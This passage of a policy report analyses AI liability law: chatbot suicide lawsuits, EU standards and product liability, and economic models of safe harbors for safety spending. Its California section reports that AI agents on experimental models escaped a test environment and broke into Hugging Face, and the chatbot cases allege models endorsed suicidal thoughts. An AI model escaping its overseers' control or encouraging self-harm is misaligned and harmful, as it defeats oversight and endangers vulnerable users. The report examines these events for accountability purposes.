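The plaintiff must then prove causation, usually by showing that proper conduct by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose experts agree that the extra newborn tests had a 40% chance of catching the fault. The tests were still worth running, since they cost $200,000 and would have cut the $600,000 expected loss by 40%, or $240,000. Yet the family would probably lose its claim over the omitted tests, because the tests had less than an even chance of catching the fault. Records of how safeguards performed can help the developer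 here if the safeguards worked, or the family if they failed.

The court sets damages last. Compensation depends on the injury, so the infant's loss is $6 million however many tests the developer ran. The developer's safety work matters again only if the family seeks punitive damages.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, lets users talk to role-playing chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, the complaint alleged that Setzer had become dependent on the chatbots and that the company knew the app's design was dangerous.

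Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by a free speech group that disagrees with the ruling, calls her analysis cursory. The ruling did not establish that the app was defective, because a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

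No court decided whether the app's design was careless or whether it caused Setzer's death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

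### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the burden of the precaution in Hand's formula may have been small.

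In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI argued mainly that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* adds that the company cited more than 100 crisis prompts, risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT, and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. The family's lawyers pointed to chats that allegedly discouraged Adam from seeking help. A jury may have to decide which parts of the same transcripts mattered more.

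In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, but no court has decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused any of the deaths.

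In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about the overlap with the state cases, so it gives little indication of who will win.

### California v. OpenAI

California's suit of November 16, 2026 concerns harm that a developer's models caused during testing, before any customer had used them. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

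The state mainly argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The complaint alleges that the company knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards while experimenting with the models, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

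Much of this would support a negligence claim, but the state did not bring one. It sued for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly for misleading the public about safety, so it does not have to put a value on any one victim's injury. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, that would be only $200,000 per defendant, but it might count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The orders the state wants could cost OpenAI far more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, is asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

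The court has not ruled on any of these claims. OpenAI announced the break-in, so the dispute is mainly over whether its precautions were inadequate, whether its statements about safety were misleading, and whether its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

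Other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida was the first, on June 1, 2026, and its ten counts do include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### Bills that would extend case-by-case review

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would write product liability for AI into federal law. Developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, and deployers could be liable for harm they cause by misusing a system. Individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could all sue in federal court. The bill would largely settle whether AI counts as a product, but juries would still decide whether a particular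 system was defective.

Representative Lori Trahan, who had worked on the Great American AI Act draft, released her own liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. A third party could be a company like Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the model that attacked it.

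A Senate draft from September 2026 combines a broad duty with a power to stop releases. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. According to Stan's (2026) summary of Reuters reporting, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. The bill's effect on safety spending would depend heavily on whether injured people could sue for a breach of the new duty and whether the override reached ordinary state lawsuits.

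Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether to block a model's release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes the plan, which Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided this did not compromise their independence. An evaluator that found a sufficiently grave risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

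A model would qualify only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. A faulty dosing model would fall far short of this threshold, so lawsuits would remain the main check on it.

The Senate draft would let the government block a model, and the company would have to sue to overturn the decision. Anthropic's plan would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model, which protects developers better against a mistaken ban but could allow a dangerous model to be released while the case is pending. Both plans provide for review of the particular model before anyone is hurt, whereas a jury in an injury case considers it only afterwards.

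### The case for judging afterwards

The strongest reason to keep this kind of review is that nobody can list all of AI's dangers in advance. A court can consider whatever went wrong, including failures that a certifier did not think to test for. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that this flexibility is especially useful where companies know much more than regulators do. If the state's account of the Hugging Face case is right, for example, OpenAI had warning signs that no outside rule-maker could have seen, and a court can ask what a reasonable company would have done about them.

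Case-by-case review also gives developers a reason to take precautions beyond any official list. If a developer's engineers find a new danger, fixing it lowers the chance of a large court judgment, even if no certifier would have noticed the danger. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts across many states than a single agency, although they can still lobby legislatures to change the law.

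Lawsuits are slow. Garcia's case took more than fourteen months to reach a settlement, and the Raines' case is still undecided after fifteen. Developers may replace a model several times in that period, so a verdict could concern a product they no longer sell. The usual reply is that companies take care before any verdict, to avoid years of expensive litigation. That seems right for large claims, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't show a developer which precautions a court will require.

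The outcome is also hard to predict because each state could take its own approach to misuse, as states have partly done with guns. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty without giving anyone immunity, for instance by defining AI as a product, as the AI LEAD Act does.

Proving causation is a more basic problem. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model, and several companies may have helped build the tool. Chatbot cases are easier because the conversations leave a transcript. Agents can leave detailed records too, but the developer usually holds them. California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, though the company says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. A duty to keep records and report incidents would help plaintiffs, and juries could still decide whether a company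 took reasonable care.

Most tort claims settle, which leaves other developers with little guidance. They learned from *Garcia* that a suit over a chatbot could survive a motion to dismiss, but not what the company should have done differently. A settlement can still deter carelessness because it costs money, although when the terms are secret, competitors cannot tell how much.

Tort law's hardest weakness to answer seems to be that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to buy a $300 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be well worth it to everyone else. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability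 would be unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law cannot solve this problem alone and would choose regulation if they could have only one, but they want both.

### Have lawsuits changed what AI companies do?

The clearest example is a court order against OpenAI. In April 2026 a woman sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order directly controlled what OpenAI could do, but it covered only one account, which the company had already suspended.

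Broader changes have followed other suits, but the reasons for them are less clear. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued. It had almost certainly planned some of them earlier, although the suit may have affected when it announced them. By late November it had introduced parental controls and formed an expert council. In September 2025, Bonta told Bloomberg that he was encouraged by a talk with Altman and by the company's actions after the suit (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Bonta had raised concerns about children's safety with the company directly, so the lawsuit was not the only pressure on it.

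Character.AI made a more costly change in October 2025, when it stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats. The change came before the settlement, according to *Google, Character.AI Agree to Settle US Lawsuit Over Teen’s Suicide*. It came about a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge let the case proceed. The timing fits the idea that the risk of losing in court drove the decision, but the company could also have been responding to bad publicity or expecting new laws.

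OpenAI added new safeguards after the Hugging Face attack but before California's complaint, so the complaint cannot have caused them. The attorney general's investigation may have contributed, but the company already had enough reason to improve its defenses because it had just lost control of its own agents.

Internal documents could show why the companies made these changes, and some may become public if the cases reach trial. Researchers could also compare companies that families sued with similar companies that they didn't sue. But even if the lawsuits prompted these changes, the changes so far mostly address dangers that had already hurt someone. To show that open-ended liability makes developers look for new dangers, researchers would need examples of companies paying for precautions against harms that had not yet happened.

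## How does the European Union combine standards with liability?

In the European Union, a developer that follows official technical standards has strong protection against action by regulators but much less against claims by people its product injures. Two laws produce this difference. The AI Act of 2024 imposes safety duties that regulators enforce, while the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a right to compensation. The directive covers products placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026, and the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems begin a year later.

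### What following a standard proves

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves a safety function in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Their developers (called "providers" in the Act) must manage risks, use suitable training data and make the system accurate and secure, among other things. These duties are broadly worded. EU lawmakers have written product laws this way since 1985, setting only "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards.

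Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said its officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and following the standard has legal effect only after that publication.

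That effect is the "presumption of conformity". Under Article 40 (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A regulator who doubts the system would therefore need evidence that it falls short. The presumption is rebuttable, like the one in the May 2025 version of California's SB 813, but it applies before regulators, not in injury suits.

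The standards are voluntary. A developer that follows none gets no presumption of compliance and must show in its own technical documentation how the system meets each requirement. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards, the EU's term for standards written at the Commission's request. When the product contains high-risk AI, they keep that option only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise an outside certifier, called a "notified body", must do the assessment. A developer that ignores the standards may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment even if its own methods are just as safe.

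The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known international standard, and found it unsuitable for the EU AI Act's rules on quality management. The standard and the Act use "risk" to mean different things and give the management system different purposes. Colorado's repealed AI Act, by contrast, would have accepted compliance with the standard as part of a defense.

### Late standards and later deadlines

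The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the original deadline was April 2025 and the revised one was August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were supposed to start. The committee missed both deadlines for most of the work.

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It covers how a company organizes its work, including governance and documentation. According to Digital Policy Alert, it has given developers a presumption of conformity since October 14, 2026, when the Commission's decision took effect. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management standard was still a draft open for comment in May, and its *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. So far, a developer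 can get a presumption of conformity for its management system but not for its model's security.

The EU responded to the delay by postponing the duties. Its "digital omnibus" on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the AI Act when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. The postponement spares companies from interpreting broad duties alone, but the public must wait sixteen months longer for those duties to apply to the listed uses and a year longer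 for regulated products.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can sign a Code of Practice that the Commission has endorsed and use it to show that they meet their own duties under the Act. These duties include documenting the model and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing large-scale risks. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

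Signing a code of practice gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The omnibus preamble states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. A signatory to such a code therefore has a compliance method that the Commission already accepts, and any inquiry would probably start with whether the company kept its commitments. But the Commission does not have to presume that the company complied. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a complainant had wanted such an act to give the code "general validity" across the EU.

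Neither the Code nor the standards give a developer immunity from injury suits in the EU. By contrast, Illinois's failed SB 3444 could have protected a company from lawsuits over catastrophes in Illinois if it had accepted the EU's safety requirements.

### The Product Liability Directive

Like the 1985 directive it replaces, the new directive does not require the injured person to prove carelessness. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive lists software as a product, and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. American courts are still working out whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business.

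A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the relevant safety requirements. Compliance with those requirements is therefore one factor among several, much as under the default American rule.

Courts in the EU must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. They must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that a defect is excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these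 presumptions.

Two of the defenses matter most for AI. Under the first, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. The defense would probably succeed if a statute required dosing software to use an official table and the table contained an error. It would not help a manufacturer that met every requirement but whose product was dangerous for some other reason. A developer might argue that a harmonised standard counts as a legal requirement, since the EU's Court of Justice treats such standards as part of EU law, but that argument seems weak when the developer was free not to follow the standard.

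The state-of-the-art defense applies if the manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the manufacturer knew of the defect or whether its competitors looked for it. If the manufacturer still controls the product, as with a model it can update, the relevant period can extend past launch. Member states may keep existing national rules that deny this defense, and may also deny it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

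Member states may not adopt weaker rules than the directive's, and neither a contract nor a national law can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under it. No member state could therefore copy the original SB 813 and give certified developers a complete defense to claims under the directive.

### The dosing model in Europe

Suppose the dosing developer sells its model to a European hospital in September 2028, after the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin. By then the standards are complete, the developer has followed all of them, and a notified body has certified the model. No standard requires the newborn tests, and the rest of the case is the same as before.

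The regulator investigates first. The developer produces its certificate and records, and the regulator must presume that the model met the requirements the standards cover. Unless it finds evidence to the contrary, it has no basis for a fine under those requirements. The engineer's memo would matter if it showed that the developer had not followed the standards, for instance because one of them required it to act on risks its staff had identified. The regulator could still order the developer to fix or withdraw the model, because EU product safety law allows action against a compliant product that turns out to be dangerous.

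The family then sues for damages. It argues that people are entitled to expect a dose checker to catch a tenfold overdose, and that approving the overdose was an obvious malfunction. The court can consider the certificate and still find the model defective. Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, which would probably include the memo. The defense of legal compliance fails because no law made the developer skip the tests. The state-of-the-art defense probably fails too, since the memo describes tests that might have exposed the fault.

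The family would also avoid the causation problem that could defeat an American negligence claim over the missing tests. Under the directive, they have to show that the faulty model caused the injury, regardless of what the tests would have found. A pharmacist's failure to check the dose would not reduce what the developer owes them. The developer would very likely have to pay full compensation even though it had satisfied the regulator.

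### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A qualified applicant rejected by a biased hiring system has usually suffered none of these. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people sue over AI when somebody was at fault, mainly by giving them access to evidence and presuming that a breach of a duty of care had caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) reports that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The paper also quotes the proposal's definition of a duty of care, which extended to protecting fundamental rights. The rejected applicant must now rely on other law, such as national rules on negligence and discrimination.

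This gap affects how much safety work the European system is likely to encourage. Where a model could physically injure someone, the developer has two reasons to follow the standards: avoiding fines and avoiding a presumption of defect. It also has a reason to do more than the standards require, because it would owe compensation with or without the certificate. The newborn tests would therefore still be worth their cost to the developer. For a hiring system, the directive usually adds no incentive. Extra work on fairness may still prevent a discrimination suit, but the developer is probably more inclined to do only what the standard requires. Nobody can yet check these predictions, since neither the high-risk duties nor the directive has applied to any AI product.

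The state-of-the-art defense also weakens the incentive. A developer is not liable for a defect that no existing method could have found, so it has little reason under the directive to invent better methods. If it did invent one, it could no longer claim that the defects this method can find were impossible to discover.

### Who shapes the standards

Companies have much to gain from a lenient standard, because following the standard satisfies the regulator. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies". The group wanted the EU to publish the affiliations of the experts who set the standards and the minutes of their meetings.

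The Commission replied that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. A small-business organization leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer association ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

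These are fair points, but the questionnaire is weak evidence. The Commission holds no official figures on affiliations, and "independents" could include consultants with undisclosed clients. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, and the Commission acknowledges that consumer and labor groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important transparency issues remained. Her decision of November 25 found no maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026), but that does not establish that the standards are strict enough.

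The rush to finish may also affect the standards' quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, leaving the committee to address comments in the next version. A flaw raised in the consultation could therefore remain in the first edition. The two organizations call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the Commission still reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. The European Parliament and member states can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw that effect. Until it did, a developer that followed a weak standard would keep its presumption of conformity before regulators, but a court hearing an injury claim could find the developer's product defective.

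## In theory, how should each approach change spending on safety?

Economists have worked since the 1970s on how the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies spend on preventing accidents. A small example with invented numbers covers most of their results. A developer spends x million dollars on making a model safe, and the expected harm to other people, also in millions, is

H(x) = 100 / (1 + x)

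With no safety work, expected harm is $100 million. The first million dollars of work halves it, but later millions achieve less. The ninth prevents about $1.1 million of harm and the tenth only $0.9 million, so the tenth costs more than it saves. The total cost to everyone is

T(x) = x + 100 / (1 + x)

This is lowest where one more dollar of safety work prevents exactly one dollar of harm:

1 − 100 / (1 + x)² = 0, so (1 + x)² = 100 and x = 9

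The developer then spends $9 million on safety, leaving $10 million of expected harm, for a total of $19 million. This calculation applies Judge Hand's comparison of burden and risk to each extra dollar spent.

### Full liability, with and without a harbor

If the developer faces strict liability and pays for all the harm its model does, its own costs equal the total cost, so it spends 9 on safety. No court or regulator has to know that 9 is the right amount.

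Now suppose a legislature offers a safe harbor. Once the developer has paid for the prescribed process, spending more on safety saves it nothing. It will therefore either spend exactly the prescribed amount or decline the harbor and face its background liability, which costs it 19. It will accept the harbor if the prescribed process costs less than 19.

With a harbor at $4 million, the developer spends $4 million, expected harm doubles to $20 million, and the total cost rises to $24 million. With a harbor at $14 million, the developer spends $14 million, which leaves about $6.7 million of expected harm and a total cost of about $20.7 million. The last $5 million of that spending is wasteful because it prevents only $3.3 million of harm. But setting the harbor $5 million too low costs society three times as much as setting it $5 million too high, because the first dollars spent on safety prevent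 the most harm in this example.

Developers differ in how dangerous their products are, and a legislature rarely knows by how much. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety rules under this kind of uncertainty. In the model, each company knows how much harm its own accident would cause, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across companies. The best single rule suits the average company, so riskier companies take too little care and safer ones too much. Under liability, each company uses its own knowledge to decide how much to spend on safety, so riskier companies spend more.

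A voluntary harbor can also reduce safety by attracting only the riskier developers, which then spend less than they would under full liability. Take two developers with expected harms of 20/(1 + x) and 180/(1 + x), which average out to the original curve. Under full liability, the safer one would spend about 3.5 on safety and face a total cost, including expected liability, of 7.9. It would therefore decline a harbor that requires spending of 9, the level suited to the average developer. The riskier one would spend about 12.4 under full liability and face a total cost of 25.8, so it takes the harbor and cuts its spending to 9. The expected harm from its model rises from 13.4 to 18.

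### When nobody knows what a court will require

Under negligence, a developer has to guess how much care a court will consider reasonable. If every court were certain to require 9, the developer would spend 9 and never pay damages. Suppose instead that it thinks the required level is equally likely to fall anywhere from 6 to 12. The average is still 9, but the developer now has a (12 − x)/6 chance of losing in court if it spends x within that range. Its expected bill is

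x + (12 − x)/6 × 100/(1 + x)

The bill is 14 if the developer spends 9, and it keeps falling, to 12, as spending rises to 12. The developer therefore spends 12, and the total cost is about 19.7.

Calfee and Craswell (1985) explained in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* why a court's possible errors in each direction don't cancel out. More care reduces both the damages a company would pay if it lost and its chance of losing. If a developer already spends $9 million, another million prevents about $1 million of harm. The developer has only an even chance of having to pay for that harm, so preventing it saves the developer $0.5 million on average. The extra million also lowers its chance of losing by about 17 percentage points, which saves about $1.7 million on expected harm of $10 million. Together these savings come to about $2.2 million, so the developer spends more than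 $9 million.

A harbor at 9 corrects this. It costs the developer 9 instead of 12, so the developer takes it, and the total cost falls to 19. In theory this is the best case for a safe harbor over case-by-case review, because the immunity stops the developer from wasting money on defensive precautions. But the gain is only $0.7 million, so an audit fee larger than that would cancel it unless the harbor also reduced legal fees. If the legislature set the harbor below about 6.7, the total cost would be higher than with the unpredictable courts.

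Calfee and Craswell show that a court can also correct overspending by scaling damages down. In this example, making a negligent developer pay about 46% of the harm would bring its spending back to 9 without a certificate.

Whether a company overspends also depends on how courts measure damages. Calfee and Craswell assume in their main case that a negligent company pays for all the harm it causes. If it instead pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented, falling slightly short of proper care costs it very little, so uncertainty can lead only to too little care. Under this second rule, the developer in the example would spend about 7.6.

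Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, proved that a little uncertainty about the legal standard leads to too much precaution and a great deal leads to too little. When the possible standards are spread very widely, an extra million spent on safety hardly changes the developer's odds of winning in court, so its main consideration is the chance of escaping liability altogether. For example, if there were a 27.5% chance that the court would excuse any developer, however careless, and otherwise the standard could fall anywhere from 0 to 29 million, the developer would spend only about 7.7 million.

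Kolstad and colleagues gave car accidents as an example of low uncertainty, and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of high uncertainty. AI today seems much closer to genetic engineering in 1987. A developer facing its first lawsuits may therefore already be spending too little on safety. If so, a safe harbor meant to reduce excessive caution would address the wrong problem.

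Companies may want a harbor even when its requirements are strict. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a large company has good reason to accept less favorable rules as long as they are clear. The developer facing the 6 to 12 range would accept any harbor set below 12. A developer that dislikes risk would accept an even stricter one, although Calfee and Craswell found that such a company overspends more to begin with.

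### When developers pay for only part of the harm

Shavell combines two weaknesses of lawsuits, victims who never sue and companies that can't pay, in one formula. If h is the harm from an accident, y the company's assets and q the chance that it faces a suit, the company expects an accident to cost it

q × (the smaller of h and y)

Say an accident would do $500 million of harm, the developer has $300 million, and half of all victims never sue. Each accident then costs the developer an average of $150 million, or 30% of the harm. If the probability of an accident is 0.2/(1 + x), expected harm is still 100/(1 + x), but the developer's expected bill is

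x + 30 / (1 + x)

The bill is lowest, at about 9.95, when x = √30 − 1, or about 4.5. Expected harm is then about 18.3 and the total cost about 22.7. This developer skips worthwhile precautions, like the one in the earlier example that could not pay for a $100 billion disaster.

A safe harbor set at $9 million doubles the developer's spending on safety. The developer accepts because $9 million is slightly less than the $9.95 million it would otherwise pay. The total cost of safety spending and harm falls to $19 million. Victims as a group also gain, although they can no longer sue. Without the harbor, they suffered $18.3 million of harm and recovered about $5.5 million, for a net loss of $12.8 million. With it, they lose $10 million.

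However, the developer would refuse a slightly stricter harbor, at 10, and go on spending 4.5. If it pays for a share s of the harm, the strictest harbor it will accept is 20√s − 1, so it won't accept a harbor at 9 once s falls below a quarter. If it pays for a tenth of the harm, it spends about 2.2 without a harbor and refuses any harbor above 5.3. A voluntary harbor is therefore least able to raise spending where liability is weakest, which probably includes the largest disasters. Bills that increase developers' liability would make them more willing to accept strict harbors.

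Under Shavell's preferred remedy, companies have to meet a compulsory minimum and remain liable for any harm they do, even if they comply. Since lawsuits push the riskier companies above the minimum, the regulator can set it lower than it would without them, which saves the safer companies some expense.

In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and without lawsuits the best rule requires companies to spend at least $86.12 on care. If companies have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best minimum falls to $70. That minimum raises spending only at companies whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because lawsuits already make the rest spend more than $70. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best minimum is again $86.12, and lawsuits don't make any company spend more. Shavell noted that the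 law generally combines minimum standards and lawsuits in this way.

Kolstad and colleagues reached a similar result for courts whose standards are hard to predict. In their model, a compulsory minimum always raises precaution, so it helps when companies take too little and does harm when they already take too much. Where it helps, the regulator should set it below the ideal level of precaution, because companies conclude that courts will never require less than the minimum and may require more. Kolstad and colleagues warn that this result depends on how companies revise their expectations.

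Immunity therefore has a fairly small role. Under a compulsory minimum of 9, the developer facing the 6 to 12 range would still spend 12 to be safe from suit, while immunity would bring its spending down to 9. But for the developer that pays for only 30% of harm, a compulsory process at 9 produces the same spending as the harbor and lets victims keep their claims. Immunity is useful there mainly when the legislature is unwilling to make the process compulsory. Illinois did make audits compulsory for the largest developers.

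### Work that a certifier cannot check

Suppose now that only half of the spending on the prescribed process, rather than all of it, reduces risk, and the rest goes on documents and tests that make no difference. A developer that spends 9 to qualify for the safe harbor then does only 4.5 worth of useful work. Expected harm is about 18.2, which brings the total cost to about 27.2, compared with a total of 22.7 under weak liability alone.

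Under weak liability, the developer was already doing about 4.5 worth of useful work, so this harbor doubles spending without making the public safer, and victims lose the compensation they used to receive. The harbor would be better than no harbor only if at least 70% of the prescribed spending were useful.

The table compares the cases, in millions of dollars.

| Legal position | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost | Developer's own expected cost |
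|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Full liability, harbor at 4 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Full liability, harbor at 14 | 14 | 6.7 | 20.7 | 14 |
| Negligence, standard between 6 and 12 | 12 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 12 |
| Negligence, standard between 6 and 12, harbor at 9 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| Developer pays for 30% of harm | 4.5 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 9.95 |
| Developer pays for 30% of harm, harbor at 9 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
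| Developer pays for 30% of harm, harbor at 9, half the work useful | 9 | 18.2 | 27.2 | 9 |

The developer's own cost falls in every row with a harbor, even where the total cost rises, so Ball's market test could not distinguish good harbors from bad ones.

A certifier might require useless work because it can only require what it can check. Verifiable effort, such as running a test or preparing a signed risk assessment, produces something an auditor can inspect. Unverifiable effort can lower risk just as much, but an auditor can't easily tell whether anyone did it well. Examples include an engineer investigating a strange output for a week, or a manager taking an early doubt seriously.

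Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provide the standard theory of this problem. They model an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of the results. Critics of paying teachers according to test scores, for example, say that it would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such a bonus can do more harm than good. In another example, a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. If each hour spent on finishing sooner is an hour lost to detail, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. Commercial building contracts often do reward timely completion, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

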